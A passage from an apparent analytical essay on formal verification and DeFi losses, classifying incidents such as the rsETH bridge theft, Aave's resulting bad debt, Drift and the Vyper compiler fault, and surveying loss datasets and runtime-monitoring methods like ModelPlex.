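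This was a composition failure, because anyone could have learned from the token's code that its transfers did more than move tokens. More than a year before the loss, auditors from Consensys reported that attackers could steal from exchanges for certain tokens, and gave ERC-777 as an example. This danger was outside the scope of the formal analysis. The contracts were already in use when the auditors reported it, and anyone could still open an exchange for such a token.

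Uniswap v2 has a lock that blocks new calls until the current one has finished, so the exchange no longer relies on the assumption that other contracts won't call it partway through. Similarly, a pool that checks the date on a price doesn't have to assume that the price is current.

### The rsETH bridge

Six years to the day after the imBTC loss, a much larger one began at a bridge, a service that lets people use a token from one blockchain on another. The token was rsETH, issued by Kelp, also known as KelpDAO. Kelp takes deposits of ether, stakes them (commits them to securing networks in return for rewards) and gives depositors rsETH as a claim on them. To move rsETH from Ethereum to another blockchain, the bridge locks it in a contract and creates the same number of copies on the other side. When someone returns the copies, the bridge destroys them and releases the originals. Aave's *rsETH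 Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026) gives the invariant that should always hold:

rsETH locked on Ethereum ≥ copies on all other blockchains

The contract on Ethereum can't read other blockchains, much as the turnstile's computer can't detect who has entered the zoo, so it relies on messages. Kelp's bridge used the LayerZero messaging system, in which each application chooses one or more verifiers, services that check the blockchain a message comes from and sign the message if it is genuine. Unlike verifiers in guaranteed safe AI, they prove nothing about programs. For messages from the Unichain blockchain, Kelp used a single verifier, run by the company LayerZero Labs.

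The contracts therefore ensured that rsETH was released only on a message signed by the chosen verifier. To derive the invariant from this, one must also assume that the verifier signs only for copies that someone has destroyed.

On 18 April 2026 the verifier signed a false message, and the contract released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) explains that the attackers, whom investigators link to North Korea, had compromised two RPC servers that the verifier used to read Unichain and had knocked outside servers offline. The report says the verifier's design "assumed its RPC layer was honest". A second message, for another 40,000 rsETH, failed because Kelp had by then frozen the receiving address.

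According to LayerZero's report, the attackers did not steal the signing keys, the contract checked the signature correctly, and the verifier's rule of waiting until an event was final before signing for it gave no protection because the servers reported an invented event as final. Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) describes the money as sitting "behind a single key", but protecting that key could not prevent the theft once its owner accepted the false report.

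The two blockchains contained evidence of the fraud. Aave points out that Unichain had sent only 307 messages on this route when Ethereum accepted number 308. Anyone comparing the two counts could have seen that Unichain had not sent that message, but the contract on Ethereum had no way to make the comparison.

Runtime Verification says Kelp's contracts had been audited. The published accounts of the loss mention no formal proof of Kelp's contracts or LayerZero's. OpenZeppelin, which sells audits and continuing security reviews, says an audit does not usually examine how a project has set up an outside service, or what happens if an attacker takes over that service's servers.

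### Good loans against doubtful collateral

The attacker posted 89,567 of the stolen rsETH, then valued at about $221 million, as collateral on Aave and borrowed about $193 million, nearly all of it in WETH, a token form of ether. Aave's rules allowed these loans. The largest was $121.29 million against rsETH valued at $131.07 million. If 95% of the collateral's value counts, that loan's health factor is 0.95 × 131.07 ÷ 121.29, or about 1.03, which agrees with the range of 1.01 to 1.03 that Aave reported.

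The attacker used Aave's third version, parts of which Certora had formally verified. Certora's rules cover, among other things, the tokens that record deposits and debts and the code that stores the settings for each asset and user. Such rules can show that the contracts count rsETH correctly and apply the right limit, but not that the rsETH is backed, because Aave's contracts can't check the bridge. Aave stated that its contracts, oracles and liquidation mechanics "functioned as designed throughout". This statement describes their behaviour and doesn't depend on any particular proof, but nothing published contradicts it.

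Two days after the theft, the bridge held 40,373 rsETH to back 152,577 copies on other blockchains, which left 112,204 copies unbacked. Aave's bad debt depended on how Kelp would divide this loss. Kelp had not yet decided, so Aave modelled two possible divisions.

| | Loss shared by all holders | Loss only on other blockchains |
|---|---|---|
| Value kept by rsETH on Ethereum | about 85% | 100% |
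| Value kept by copies elsewhere | about 85% | about 26% |
| Aave's bad debt | $123.7 million | $230.1 million |
| Worst-hit WETH pool (Mantle), bad debt as share of deposits | 9.5% | 71.5% |

The first column is based on a cut of about 15%, which is 112,204 ÷ (629,689 + 112,204). Aave gives 629,689 as the original supply. After that cut, the collateral for the attacker's largest loan would have been worth about $111 million, or $10 million less than the debt.

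In the second column, the same loan is fully covered. The attacker had borrowed on Ethereum against real rsETH that had been locked in the bridge, and holders of copies on other chains would have been left with nothing. Whether Aave's largest bad loan was actually bad depended on whom Kelp chose to protect, so OpenZeppelin's description of the attacker's collateral as "backed by nothing" is too simple.

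Sharing the loss nearly halves the bad debt because every loan has some spare collateral. For example, two $90 loans, each backed by $100 of collateral, have $10 to spare apiece. If a $30 loss of collateral is split evenly between the borrowers, each loan is $5 short, for a total of $10. If one borrower bears the whole loss, that loan is $20 short, and the other borrower's spare $10 can't be used to cover it.

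People who had never owned rsETH were also affected. Borrowers had taken out all the WETH in Aave's pools on five blockchains, and Glassnode's *Anatomy of a Liquidity Freeze* found that the main pool was empty hours before Aave froze WETH lending. Depositors could not withdraw their WETH, and liquidators who seized WETH collateral could get only a claim on the empty pool, which makes liquidation less attractive. A fault in a bridge to Unichain had therefore weakened the assumption that liquidators act promptly, even for loans with no connection to Kelp.

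### "Exactly as intended"

Kelp and LayerZero blamed each other. The day after the theft, LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026) said the theft resulted directly from Kelp's decision to use one verifier, against LayerZero's advice, and that the protocol "functioned exactly as intended". Kelp replied that the setup was the default in LayerZero's own documentation, and that LayerZero had confirmed it as appropriate when Kelp expanded to other blockchains (The Block, *Kelp DAO shifts blame to LayerZero for $292 million exploit*, 2026). Kelp later accused LayerZero of blaming users for its own infrastructure failure and announced a move to a rival system run by Chainlink (yyctrader, *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack*).

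On 8 May LayerZero (2026) admitted that it had been a mistake to let its verifier act alone for high-value transactions, and said it had not monitored what the verifier was securing. In its full report ten days later, LayerZero added that Kelp had once required two verifiers on the affected bridge and had changed this to one. This suggests that Kelp did not merely leave the default in place, though it doesn't contradict Kelp's statement about what the default was. OpenZeppelin's account makes both sides' claims plausible. LayerZero's best-practice guidance recommended several verifiers, but single-verifier setups were common and appeared in LayerZero's default reference materials.

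On these accounts, the two organisations had made a circular argument of the kind that Abadi and Lamport warned about. LayerZero expected applications to guard against a deceived verifier by using more than one, while Kelp used only one and took LayerZero's approval of that setup as assurance that it was safe. Neither had guaranteed the protection that the other relied on.

LayerZero says a second required verifier would have forced the attackers to compromise both at the same time. This is right if the two are independent, but if both read Unichain through the same servers, one set of false reports would mislead both, just as one market crash disabled several of MakerDAO's keepers. LayerZero now refuses to be the only required verifier for any application and requires its verifier to compare several independent sources.

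Runtime Verification argues that a formal model of the whole bridge would have exposed the danger in advance, because the modellers would have had to list the verifier as a component and ask what happens if it fails. The company sells such models, but its argument is sound, within limits. Once the verifier is in the model, a few steps show that one false signature can empty the contract, though the model would not have shown how likely a false signature was. Runtime Verification also says that $1.07 billion in reserves was at risk, which doesn't fit Aave's figures showing that the theft left only 223 rsETH in the contract.

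### One loss, two classifications

From Aave's side this was a composition failure, because Aave treated rsETH as a sound claim on ether and the bridge did not guarantee that it was. The number of verifiers was recorded on the blockchain, so anyone could have seen that the backing of every copy depended on one company's signature. rsETH had good market data until the day of the theft, and a participant in Aave's forum argued in *Post-rsETH Post-Mortem* that Aave had treated market measures such as trading volume as sufficient evidence that collateral was safe.

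It could reasonably be called a world-model error instead. Anyone reading the settings could have seen that the bridge relied on one signer, but not that attackers would deceive that signer in April 2026. Nor could they have learned from any code how Kelp would divide the loss, which determined what Aave's collateral was worth. If Aave's assumption is taken to be "rsETH will keep its value", it was false for reasons largely outside any program.

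Composition failure is still the better description for Aave, because its risk managers could have found the missing guarantee by reading, without predicting the attack. Aave needed every rsETH to be backed, but the bridge guaranteed this only if an outside company made no mistake. With that information, the risk managers could have refused the token, accepted less of it or lent less against it.

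The bridge itself suffered a world-model error. Its contracts assumed that the verifier would report accurately on Unichain, and the report was false. The verifier is also a component, so one could call this a composition failure too, but it ran on private servers, and nobody could have established from its contract whether those servers would report accurately. It was not a specification gap, because the invariant would have held if the report had been accurate. The trusted base also held, since the right code was running and nobody had stolen the keys.

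A world-model error in one protocol can thus cause a composition failure in another, so anyone who counts losses by cause has to say whose proof or code they are judging.

### Who paid

In the end Kelp did not have to choose between its holders. A coalition called DeFi United, led by Aave, collected contributions from dozens of protocols. The Block's *DeFi United unveils plan to restore rsETH* (2026) describes the coalition's plan to convert ether into rsETH in stages and return the rsETH to the bridge. Separately, the security council of Arbitrum, one of the blockchains involved, had frozen about 30,766 ether linked to the attacker, worth roughly $71 million.

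Aave also had to seize the attacker's collateral, but its rules did not allow this while the health factors stayed above 1. According to The Block's *Aave liquidates Kelp DAO attacker's remaining rsETH positions*, Aave's voters approved a plan to change the oracle's price for rsETH temporarily so that the loans could be liquidated, then restore the true price. A proof that assumes accurate prices would not have applied during this operation, and the people who made that assumption false were trying to help the depositors.

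*Aave Plans Sweeping Risk Overhaul After Kelp Hack* (2026) reports that by the end of May, rsETH was fully backed again and Aave had returned its WETH lending settings to normal after nearly six weeks of emergency measures. Voters had approved the transfer of the frozen ether, but it had not yet been carried out. Aave's figures of $123.7 million and $230.1 million thus remained estimates of what might have happened. The contributors to the rescue bore much of the cost, though no contract obliged them to.

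### What safe composition could mean

Assume-guarantee reasoning requires someone to write down the right assumptions. Some researchers have instead tried to define safe composition by how much money an adversary can take.

Babel, Daian and colleagues proposed an early definition of safe composition in *Clockwork Finance* (2021). It starts from extractable value, the most that someone can gain by choosing and ordering transactions. A new contract composes safely with the existing ones if adding it raises this amount by no more than a small fraction. One difficulty is that a contract giving $100 to whoever asks first also raises the amount, even though it harms no other contract.

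Bartoletti, Marchesin and Zunino address this in *DeFi composability as MEV non-interference* (2023), where MEV stands for maximal extractable value. They look only at losses from the new contracts and compare two numbers:

- the most an adversary can take from the new contracts by calling only those contracts;
- the most an adversary can take from them by calling the older contracts as well.

If the numbers are equal, the older contracts give the adversary no extra power over the new ones, and the composition is safe in this sense. The contract that gives away $100 passes, because the adversary gets $100 either way.

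A lending pool that takes its price from a small automated exchange fails when an adversary can also trade on that exchange. Suppose it lends 80% of the value of collateral at the exchange's price. An adversary who can use only the pool can't make it lend too much, and so gains nothing. If the adversary can also trade on the exchange, spending $1,000 on 50 tokens raises the price from $10 to $40, as in the earlier example of a small exchange. The 50 tokens now count as $2,000 of collateral, so the adversary can borrow $1,600 against them, although selling them back would bring in only $1,000. By keeping the loan and giving up the tokens, the adversary gains at least $600.

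An older contract can also help an adversary just by supplying money, as flash loans do. Bartoletti and colleagues therefore give a version of the definition for adversaries who already have enough money not to need it.

The definition is useful because it doesn't require a list of the ways one contract might disturb another. But its result depends on what the adversary can do. If the adversary can only call contracts, Kelp's bridge gives it no extra power over Aave, because it can't forge the verifier's signature. If the adversary can also make the verifier sign a false message, it can use the bridge to obtain collateral for loans it doesn't intend to repay. Bartoletti and colleagues also add up losses at fixed token prices, but Aave's possible loss came from a change in the value of rsETH.

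Control engineers face a related problem, because two systems that each settle down after a disturbance may not settle once they are connected. Engineers often prove that a system settles by using a Lyapunov function, a number that measures how far the system is from rest and falls over time, like the energy of a swing with friction. A 2026 paper by Capucci and Myers examines how to compose these functions.

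Imagine two lenders, each with a shortfall. On its own, each would work off half of its shortfall every day. But they hold each other's tokens, so each also takes on a fraction c of the other's shortfall. If the shortfalls today are x and y, the total tomorrow is

(0.5x + cy) + (0.5y + cx) = (0.5 + c)(x + y)

With c = 0.4 the total falls by 10% a day, and with c = 0.6 it rises by 10% a day. Each lender's proof that it recovers on its own is correct in both cases. Combining the proofs requires a limit on c, which is an assumption about how strongly a lender's neighbours can affect it. Real lenders could enforce such a limit by capping how much of another project's token they accept.

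### Components that nobody has written yet

All of these methods work best on a closed system, where the engineers know every component. With three contracts, they have three sets of assumptions to match. In DeFi, anyone can add another contract later, as happened with the exchange for imBTC, and a proof made today would have to cover it. If the proof relies on any assumption about new code, somebody can write code that violates it.

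One way to avoid this problem is to assume nothing about other contracts. Uniswap's second version does this for calls in the middle of a trade by using a lock. A proof can then hold no matter what other contracts people write. But it can't guarantee anything that depends on those contracts, which usually includes the value of their tokens. The Level 5 specifications of Dalrymple and colleagues have the same limit because they must hold in every possible world.

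Another way is to control admission, as Aave does by deciding which tokens each market accepts. The 12 of its 23 markets that did not list rsETH had no direct exposure to it. Within a market, however, borrowers with different collateral draw on the same pools, so someone who deposited only WETH in the Mantle market was relying on every asset that Aave accepted there and on every bridge behind those assets.

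After the loss, Aave Labs published stricter listing requirements covering bridges, oracles, centralisation and the market for each token. They apply to existing listings as well as new ones, because a component can change after someone has checked it. According to LayerZero, an account designated by Kelp could change the number of verifiers on the bridge. Anyone who examined the bridge before Kelp changed the setting would have found two verifiers, and nothing in Aave's contracts would have alerted them when the number fell to one.

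## How often each cause occurs, and losses that fit none of the three

The incidents in the last three sections were picked because they are instructive, so they can't show how common each kind of failure is. Several groups have counted DeFi losses more systematically, but they sorted them by their own categories rather than by which part of a proof failed. Most of their data also ends before 2025, so it describes an earlier market.

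### Code, prices and keys

In *SoK*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2022) collected 181 incidents from public lists and labelled the causes by hand. The incidents occurred on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain from April 2018 to April 2022, with total losses of at least $3.24 billion. Four of the causes match the classes used here fairly well.

| Cause in the survey | Incidents | Closest class |
|---|---|---|
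| Missing logic or missing check | 44 (24%) | Coding error, or specification gap if a proof had passed the code |
| Manipulation of a price on the blockchain | 28 (15%) | Composition failure or world-model error |
| Compromised private key or wallet | 22 (12%) | Failure of the trusted base |
| Token that didn't fit the expected standard | 9 (5%) | Composition failure |

Zhou and colleagues could not count specification gaps, because they did not record what anyone had proved.

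Manipulated prices are more prominent among bugs that reach live contracts than among those that reviewers find beforehand. In *Demystifying Exploitable Bugs in Smart Contracts*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues studied 516 bugs from 2021 and 2022. Most came from Code4rena, a site where outside reviewers compete for prizes by finding bugs before a project launches. The rest came from reports of attacks and of bugs that ethical hackers had found in live contracts. The researchers excluded bugs that were out of scope or that existing tools could detect, which left 271 contest bugs and 35 live ones.

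Price manipulation accounted for 16 of the contest bugs (6%) but 12 of the live ones (34%). Accounting errors were more common in the contests (72 bugs, 27%) than in the live sample (3 bugs, 9%). Reviewers seem to be good at catching wrong arithmetic and worse at noticing that somebody can move a price, since three quarters of the price bugs in the contests had only one finder. The live sample is small, however. Zhang and colleagues define price manipulation as the misuse of a price source that works properly, so many of these cases would be composition failures.

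A later study suggests that code flaws then began to cause a larger share of losses again. Chowdhary (2026), in *Flash loan attackers shift to logic exploits, study finds*, reports on peer-reviewed work by Tim Hall and Remo Stieger in the *Journal of Financial Crime*. They identified 72 flash-loan attacks on seven blockchains between February 2020 and July 2024, which cost $1.211 billion. Flaws in protocol logic, rather than manipulated price feeds, accounted for 28% of the losses up to January 2022 and 55% afterwards.

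Much of this shift may come from a single event. The largest attack in the study cost $197 million, which matches Euler's loss in March 2023, and the study has a category for flaws in "donate" functions, the kind of flaw Euler had. Losses in the second period were at most the $1.211 billion total. If they equalled it, removing Euler would cut logic flaws' share of losses from 55% to 46%, and if they were smaller, the share would fall further. The direction of the change may well be right, but 72 attacks are too few to measure its size when a handful of them account for most of the money.

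*Beyond the Audit*, a newer analysis by Bonuccelli that the security firm Dedaub published in September 2026, covers 135 incidents from January 2024 to August 2026, with losses of $4.89 billion. Operational failures, meaning stolen keys, phishing, malware and abuse of privileged access, caused 44 of the incidents (33%) but 67% of the losses. Dedaub used AI to extract the data from Rekt, a site that reports on crypto thefts, and to assign the causes. The firm sells the operational assessments that the article recommends.

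### Why the counts disagree

Dedaub's breakdown depends heavily on whether one counts incidents or money. Operational failures in its sample cost an average of about $74 million each, compared with $15 million for incidents an audit could address. One theft in 2025, presumably the one from Bybit, accounts for about 29% of all the money lost. Bybit is a centrally run exchange and not part of DeFi. Without that theft, the operational share of losses drops from 67% to 53%.

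The label on a single large incident can matter as much. In Dedaub's figures for 2026, operational failures account for 33.9% of $1.24 billion, or about $420 million. The thefts from Drift and the rsETH bridge, both in April, total about $575 million. If the sample includes both, Dedaub can't have counted both in full as operational failures, and the article mentions one large incident "of mixed cause". Putting both in that category would raise the share to about 57%. The apparent fall from 77% in 2025 could therefore be partly due to labelling.

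Zhou and colleagues found faults in contract code in 42% of incidents, in protocol design in 40%, and in outside services and operations in 30%. These figures add up to more than 100% because they counted more than one cause for some incidents. Researchers who allowed only one cause per incident would have to decide, for instance, whether Bonzo Lend's loss came from Supra's faulty check or from relying on a single price feed.

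Studies also differ in what they count as an incident. Carpentier-Desjardins, Paquet-Clouston and colleagues (2023) collected 1,141 crime events from 2017 onwards, six times as many as Zhou and colleagues did, partly because they included frauds by the people running the projects. Such frauds made up 40% of the events but only 17% of the damage, according to the Complexity Science Hub, where some of the researchers work. Totals differ even for a single technique. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) cite 135 flash-loan attacks by November 2025 in *FlashShield*, nearly twice as many as Hall and Stieger found up to July 2024.

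Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, excluded attacks by insiders and attacks involving components outside the blockchain, so their data could not include a case like Drift or the rsETH bridge, whatever its size. Their best-known result, that existing tools can't detect about 80% of exploitable bugs, therefore applies only to bugs in contracts, not to all losses. *SmartInv* (2024) reports a similar figure, 81%, for bugs that depend on what a particular application is supposed to do.

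### What proofs might have stopped

Most tools miss such bugs because they have no specification of what the application should do. *Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools* (Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues, 2023) tested five automated tools that look for known kinds of error. It ran them on 127 attacks from the data of Zhou and colleagues; together, the attacks had caused losses of $2.33 billion. The tools had checks for the causes of 32 attacks but detected only 11, which had caused losses of about $150 million. All 11 involved reentrancy, in which a contract can be called again before an earlier call has finished, as happened to Uniswap's imBTC exchange.

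Chaliasos and colleagues then estimated that tools that check a written property, including formal verification, could have prevented 47 attacks (37%), which caused $1.12 billion in losses.

This is an estimate of what verification might do, made without writing any properties or running a prover. The 47 attacks are all those in two categories, missing logic or checks (42) and logic errors (5). The estimate assumes that somebody would have written the right property each time, but Balancer shows that even specialists may not. On the other hand, it leaves out price manipulation, where a proved limit on borrowing can reduce the damage.

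Chaliasos and colleagues give a combined total of 75 attacks, or 59%, for both kinds of tool. That total must include attacks that the automated tools had checks for but missed. If we count only the 11 attacks that the automated tools detected, the combined total is at most 58, or 46%.

### No dataset of verified code

None of these datasets separates formally verified code from the rest. They therefore can't show that verification lowers losses, or that it fails to.

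Audits, for which Zhou and colleagues did collect data, show why figures are also needed for protocols that were not attacked. Of 776 protocols, 563 (73%) had been audited. Attackers had hit 23 of the audited protocols (4%) and 33 of the 213 others (15%), so unaudited protocols were attacked almost four times as often. Data on the 56 victims alone could make audits look of little use, because 41% of the victims had been audited.

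Zhou and colleagues infer that an audit can cut the chance of an attack by a factor of four, though they call this a rough approximation. The audits may not be the cause, because teams that pay for one may be more careful in other ways. The list of audits also dates from June 2022, after the attacks, so a protocol first audited because of an attack would count as audited, while one that closed after an attack could not get an audit afterwards. Using a statistical model, they found no strong evidence that audits and emergency pauses reduced the harm among protocols that had been attacked.

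For verified code, nobody has published even the first half of this comparison. Calculating a loss rate requires the number of verified protocols that did not lose money, as well as a list of those that did. Even that rate would not be enough for a fair comparison, because teams often pay for proofs when their contracts hold a lot of money, which also attracts attackers. If verified protocols lost twice as much on average as unverified ones but held ten times as much, they would have lost one-fifth as much per dollar deposited.

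Recording "verified" as a yes or no would also be misleading. Aave V2 would have been a yes in 2020, although nobody had yet specified its solvency rule. A useful dataset would include every protocol, even those that nobody attacked, and record which contracts and properties each proof covered, the date, and how much money was at stake.

Zhang and colleagues do mention in passing one victim whose code had been formally verified, the lending protocol Compound. They write that a bug which cost Compound more than $80 million survived nine rounds of auditing and "even formal verification". That remark doesn't establish whether a proof covered the version of the code that failed, or whether the bug violated a property that had been proved. The case can't count as evidence for either side until the verifier's own report settles these questions.

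### The Vyper compiler

In July 2023 attackers took roughly $70 million from several pools on Curve, an automated exchange, even though the pools' source code included a protection against this kind of attack. Much of the money was later recovered.

The developers wrote the pools in Vyper, a language for smart contracts. Sending ether to another contract can run that contract's code, so the pools needed a lock against reentrancy, like the one in Uniswap v2. Vyper lets a developer put several functions behind the same lock with a short note in the source code. Three 2021 versions of the compiler gave each function its own lock instead. While one function was running, a caller could not enter it again but could enter another function that should have shared its lock.

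Later versions of the compiler did not have this fault, but the pools were already running bytecode from the old ones. Anyone who read the source code carefully would have concluded that the pools were safe, and so would a prover that works on source code. Its proof would have been valid, but for a different program from the one running. Etherscan's label would not have revealed the fault either.

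No formal proof appears to have covered these pools. A proof about the source code would have missed the fault, because the compiler would have been part of its trusted base. Certora's prover analyses bytecode, so it doesn't need to trust the compiler. An ordinary test could also have exposed the fault, because tests run the compiled program, but only if somebody had thought to test a protection that was plainly there in the source.

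The older counts contained no sign of this. None of the 127 attacks in Chaliasos and colleagues' data resulted from an outdated compiler. If those attacks were a random sample, we could conclude with 95% confidence that such faults cause fewer than about 2.3% of attacks, but we could not put a limit on how much one of them could cost.

### Drift

Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, estimated that it lost about $280 million on 1 April 2026. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026), Drift said an attacker had taken over the administrative powers of its Security Council, a small group that could change the protocol's settings. Digital Money Box's *$285M Bug Or Human Error* reports that Drift ruled out a bug in its code.

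The Council's keys protected those powers, but the published accounts contain no report that anyone stole the keys. According to wublock, in *Drift Loses $285 Million*, Drift blamed the loss on approvals that several members had given, most likely because someone had deceived them or disguised what they were signing, and on the durable nonces those approvals used. Durable nonces are a Solana feature that keeps a signed transaction valid until somebody submits it, whereas an ordinary one soon expires, so the attacker could collect approvals and use them later. When the security firm BlockSec analysed the loss, Drift had not yet published a full post-mortem, so the deception of the signers is a probable but not established cause.

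Halborn's *Explained* adds that a few days earlier the Council had switched to requiring two approvals out of five and had removed the waiting period before changes took effect. Once the attackers controlled the settings, they made Drift accept a token at an artificial price of $1 and withdrew real assets against it. This differs from Bonzo Lend's price error, in which a false price got past a check, because the attackers controlled which prices Drift accepted. A list of incidents could still record both as price errors.

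Requiring more approvals can make an attack much less likely to succeed. If an attacker has a 10% chance of fooling each of five signers, independently of the others, the chance of fooling at least two is about 8%, and the chance of fooling at least three is about 0.9%. The benefit of requiring a third approval shrinks if the same story or misleading screen works on several signers.

No formal proof appears to have covered Drift's contracts. A prover could have shown that nobody can change the settings without two valid approvals, and that would have remained true throughout the theft. But the assumption that members approve only the changes they intend failed. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, treats the case as an abuse of human trust by North Korean actors.

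That makes it look like a world-model error about people, and the rsETH bridge, which also accepted a valid signature obtained by deception, counted as one. But the bridge's verifier signed a report about another blockchain, an input the bridge's code was built to process, whereas the Council's approvals gave away control of Drift itself, including settings that a proof about its loans would have to take as given. Keys belong to the trusted base because they are supposed to keep that control with the right people, and at Drift they didn't. Failure of the trusted base therefore describes the loss better, though a reader who reserves that term for stolen keys could reasonably disagree.

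*Solana weighs durable nonce removal after Drift exploit* (Brooks, 2026) puts Drift's loss at $295 million and reports that Solana's developers responded in November 2026 by proposing to remove durable nonces, with deactivation planned for 2027. Exchanges and custodians that sign transactions offline would have to change how they work. Removing durable nonces would make old approvals expire, but a signer could still be deceived into giving a new one.

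### The incidents classified

The table below lists, by date, the incidents discussed so far. "Disputed" means that another class would be reasonable or that important facts are missing. "Coding error" covers losses in which the code broke a rule and an attempted proof would have exposed the error.

Leaving aside Compound, six of the fourteen rows involve code that had been at least partly formally verified. The published record does not show a proved property failing in any of the six. These are selected cases, so the proportions do not estimate overall rates.

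| Incident | Verification status | Proved property | False or missing premise | Class | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MakerDAO auctions, March 2020 | Verified | Each function matches its specification | False: bidders with enough DAI compete for collateral | World-model error (behaviour) | About 5.4 million DAI |
| Uniswap v1 and imBTC, April 2020 | Pricing formula verified | Rounding never lowers the product of the balances | False: a transfer only moves tokens | Composition failure | A few hundred thousand dollars |
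| Compound, 2021 | Audited; verification disputed | Not established | Not established | Disputed | More than $80 million |
| MakerDAO's accounting equation, 2022 | Verified | Each function matches its specification | Missing: a proof that the equation follows | Specification gap (disputed, as nothing was lost) | None |
| Mango Markets, October 2022 | No proof known | None known | False: borrowers can't move the price of their collateral | World-model error (liquidity) | About $110 million, of which $67 million returned |
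| Euler v1, March 2023 | Audited; no proof known | None known | Missing: a solvency check in one function | Coding error | About $197 million, later recovered |
| Curve pools and Vyper, July 2023 | No proof known | None known | False: the bytecode does what the source says | Failure of the trusted base | Roughly $70 million, much of it returned |
| Balancer v2, November 2025 | Verified | Users' pool tokens never exceed the supply; no new ones without new assets | Missing: no operation lowers the value of a pool token | Specification gap | About $128 million, of which $28 million recovered |
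| Morpho markets with fixed prices, November 2025 and March 2026 | Core contracts verified; oracles chosen by market creators | Rules of the core contracts | False: the token keeps its fixed price | World-model error (price); disputed for depositors who misunderstood the oracle | Not established |
| Venus and THE, March 2026 | Not established | Not established | Missing: an effective cap on collateral. False: the market can absorb the collateral | Coding error, made worse by a thin market (disputed) | Just over $2 million of bad debt |
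| Drift, April 2026 | No proof known | None known | False: the Council approves only changes it intends | Failure of the trusted base (disputed: world-model error) | $280 million to $295 million |
| rsETH bridge, April 2026 | Audited; no proof known | None known | False: the verifier reports correctly on Unichain | World-model error (disputed: composition failure) | About $292 million |
| Aave v3 and rsETH, April 2026 | Parts verified | Rules for deposit and debt tokens and for stored settings | False: every rsETH is backed | Composition failure (disputed: world-model error) | $123.7 million or $230.1 million of bad debt in Aave's two scenarios, before the rescue |
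| Bonzo Lend, July 2026 | No proof known | None known | False: a price that passes Supra's check is close to the market price | World-model error (price) and composition failure (disputed) | About $9 million, plus $1 million that a second borrower promised to return |

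## Detecting and limiting departures from the model

Bonzo Lend kept lending after its price for SAUCE had become absurd, and Kelp's bridge released rsETH because of an event that never happened. Neither program could detect that one of its premises had become false. Engineers can prepare for this by checking the premises while the system runs, proving safety for several models or a range of inputs, or limiting the damage a failure can do.

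### Checking the model while the system runs

Dalrymple and colleagues want a runtime monitor to hand control to a backup system when observations contradict the world model. It is hard to know what the monitor should check. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives the check from the verified model. The method is for systems in which software controls something physical, such as a car, and the paper's running example is a water tank that must not overflow.

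Let m be the tank's capacity, x the current level and ε the longest time between two decisions by the controller. In the model, the level changes at exactly the rate f that the controller chooses. The tank then provably never overflows if the controller always keeps to

f ≤ (m − x) ÷ ε

If a 100-litre tank holds 95 litres and decisions are made at least every 10 seconds, the inflow can be at most 0.5 litres a second.

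It would be simplest to monitor the safety property itself, that the level is no higher than m. Mitsch and Platzer reject this because the check fails only once the tank has overflowed. They use three monitors instead:

- The controller monitor tests each decision against the formula before it takes effect. If the decision fails, a fallback action that has a safety proof replaces it.
- The model monitor compares successive measurements with the model, for example whether the level rose by as much as the chosen flow predicts.
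- The prediction monitor tests whether a decision would still be safe if the real flow differed from the model's by up to a stated amount.

Because of the controller monitor, nobody has to verify the controller, which can be a machine-learning system.

Suppose the 100-litre tank contains 90 litres and the next measurement is 10 seconds away. The model allows an inflow of 1 litre a second, which would fill the tank exactly by then. If the real flow is 1.2 litres a second, the tank overflows before the model monitor receives that measurement. A prediction monitor that allows for an error of 0.2 would have limited the inflow to 0.8, preventing the overflow. If the error had been 0.5, the tank would have overflowed anyway. Mitsch and Platzer say that no guarantee is possible if the real system can be arbitrarily far from the model. The prediction monitor therefore assumes only that the flow is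 within 0.2 of f, rather than exactly f.

ModelPlex builds the model monitor from the statement that some run of the model leads from the previous measurements to the current ones. Evaluating this statement directly would take too long because the model contains loops and differential equations. A theorem prover therefore reduces it beforehand to arithmetic conditions on the measured values and proves that these conditions imply the original statement. If the measurements meet the conditions, the safety proof applies to that step of the real system. Mitsch and Platzer warn that people easily get such conditions wrong when they write them by hand.

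Unlike the tank, which has a gauge for the relevant quantity, a lending pool cannot directly measure the true price of its collateral, so a monitor could only compare the price the oracle reports with a second price feed.

### Several models at once

A monitor with one model can only fall back when that model fails. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, use several models in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Each model has a proof of safety, and the program takes only actions that are safe under all of them. When an observation contradicts a model, the program drops that model.

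For example, a car travelling at speed v with brakes that slow it at rate B needs a distance of v²/(2B) to stop. At 20 metres per second, that is 50 metres if B is 4 metres per second squared and 25 metres if B is 8. If either value of B could be right, the car must stay at least 50 metres from an obstacle. If it brakes once and slows at 8, the program can rule out the model in which B is 4 and let the car go as close as 25 metres. One version of the method therefore gives priority to safe actions that will rule out a model.

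Fulton and Platzer prove that the system stays safe if one model in the set is accurate and some action is always safe under all the remaining models. They also simulated a cruise control with an unknown error in its acceleration. It had no safety violations over 1,000 training episodes, while an earlier method based on a single model had 204 crashes. The right model was in the set, so the simulation supports the theorem but doesn't test the assumption that the set contains an accurate model.

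On ice, B might be 3, and the car would need 67 metres. Neither model allows for that, so the guarantee no longer applies. Braking would show that both models are wrong, but the basic algorithm as published would then impose no restrictions. It allows any action that is safe under every remaining model, and with no models left, every action qualifies. The theorem excludes this case by assumption, but a real system would need a rule for it, such as stopping the car.

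The method still works against an opponent who behaves well at first, provided that the set of models includes one with such an opponent. Suppose that in one model of a lending pool all traders are harmless, while in another somebody will manipulate the price once the pool holds $10 million. Until then both models predict the same observations, so the second can't be ruled out and the pool's limits must stay cautious. This protects the pool, but it may mean that the limits can never be relaxed.

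### How wrong can a price be?

Another approach is to prove safety for every price within some distance of the true one. *Safeguarding DeFi Smart Contracts against Oracle Deviations* (Deng, Du and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that analyses a protocol's code to extract the condition for allowing a loan. A solver then searches for the largest oracle error at which every permitted loan is still covered.

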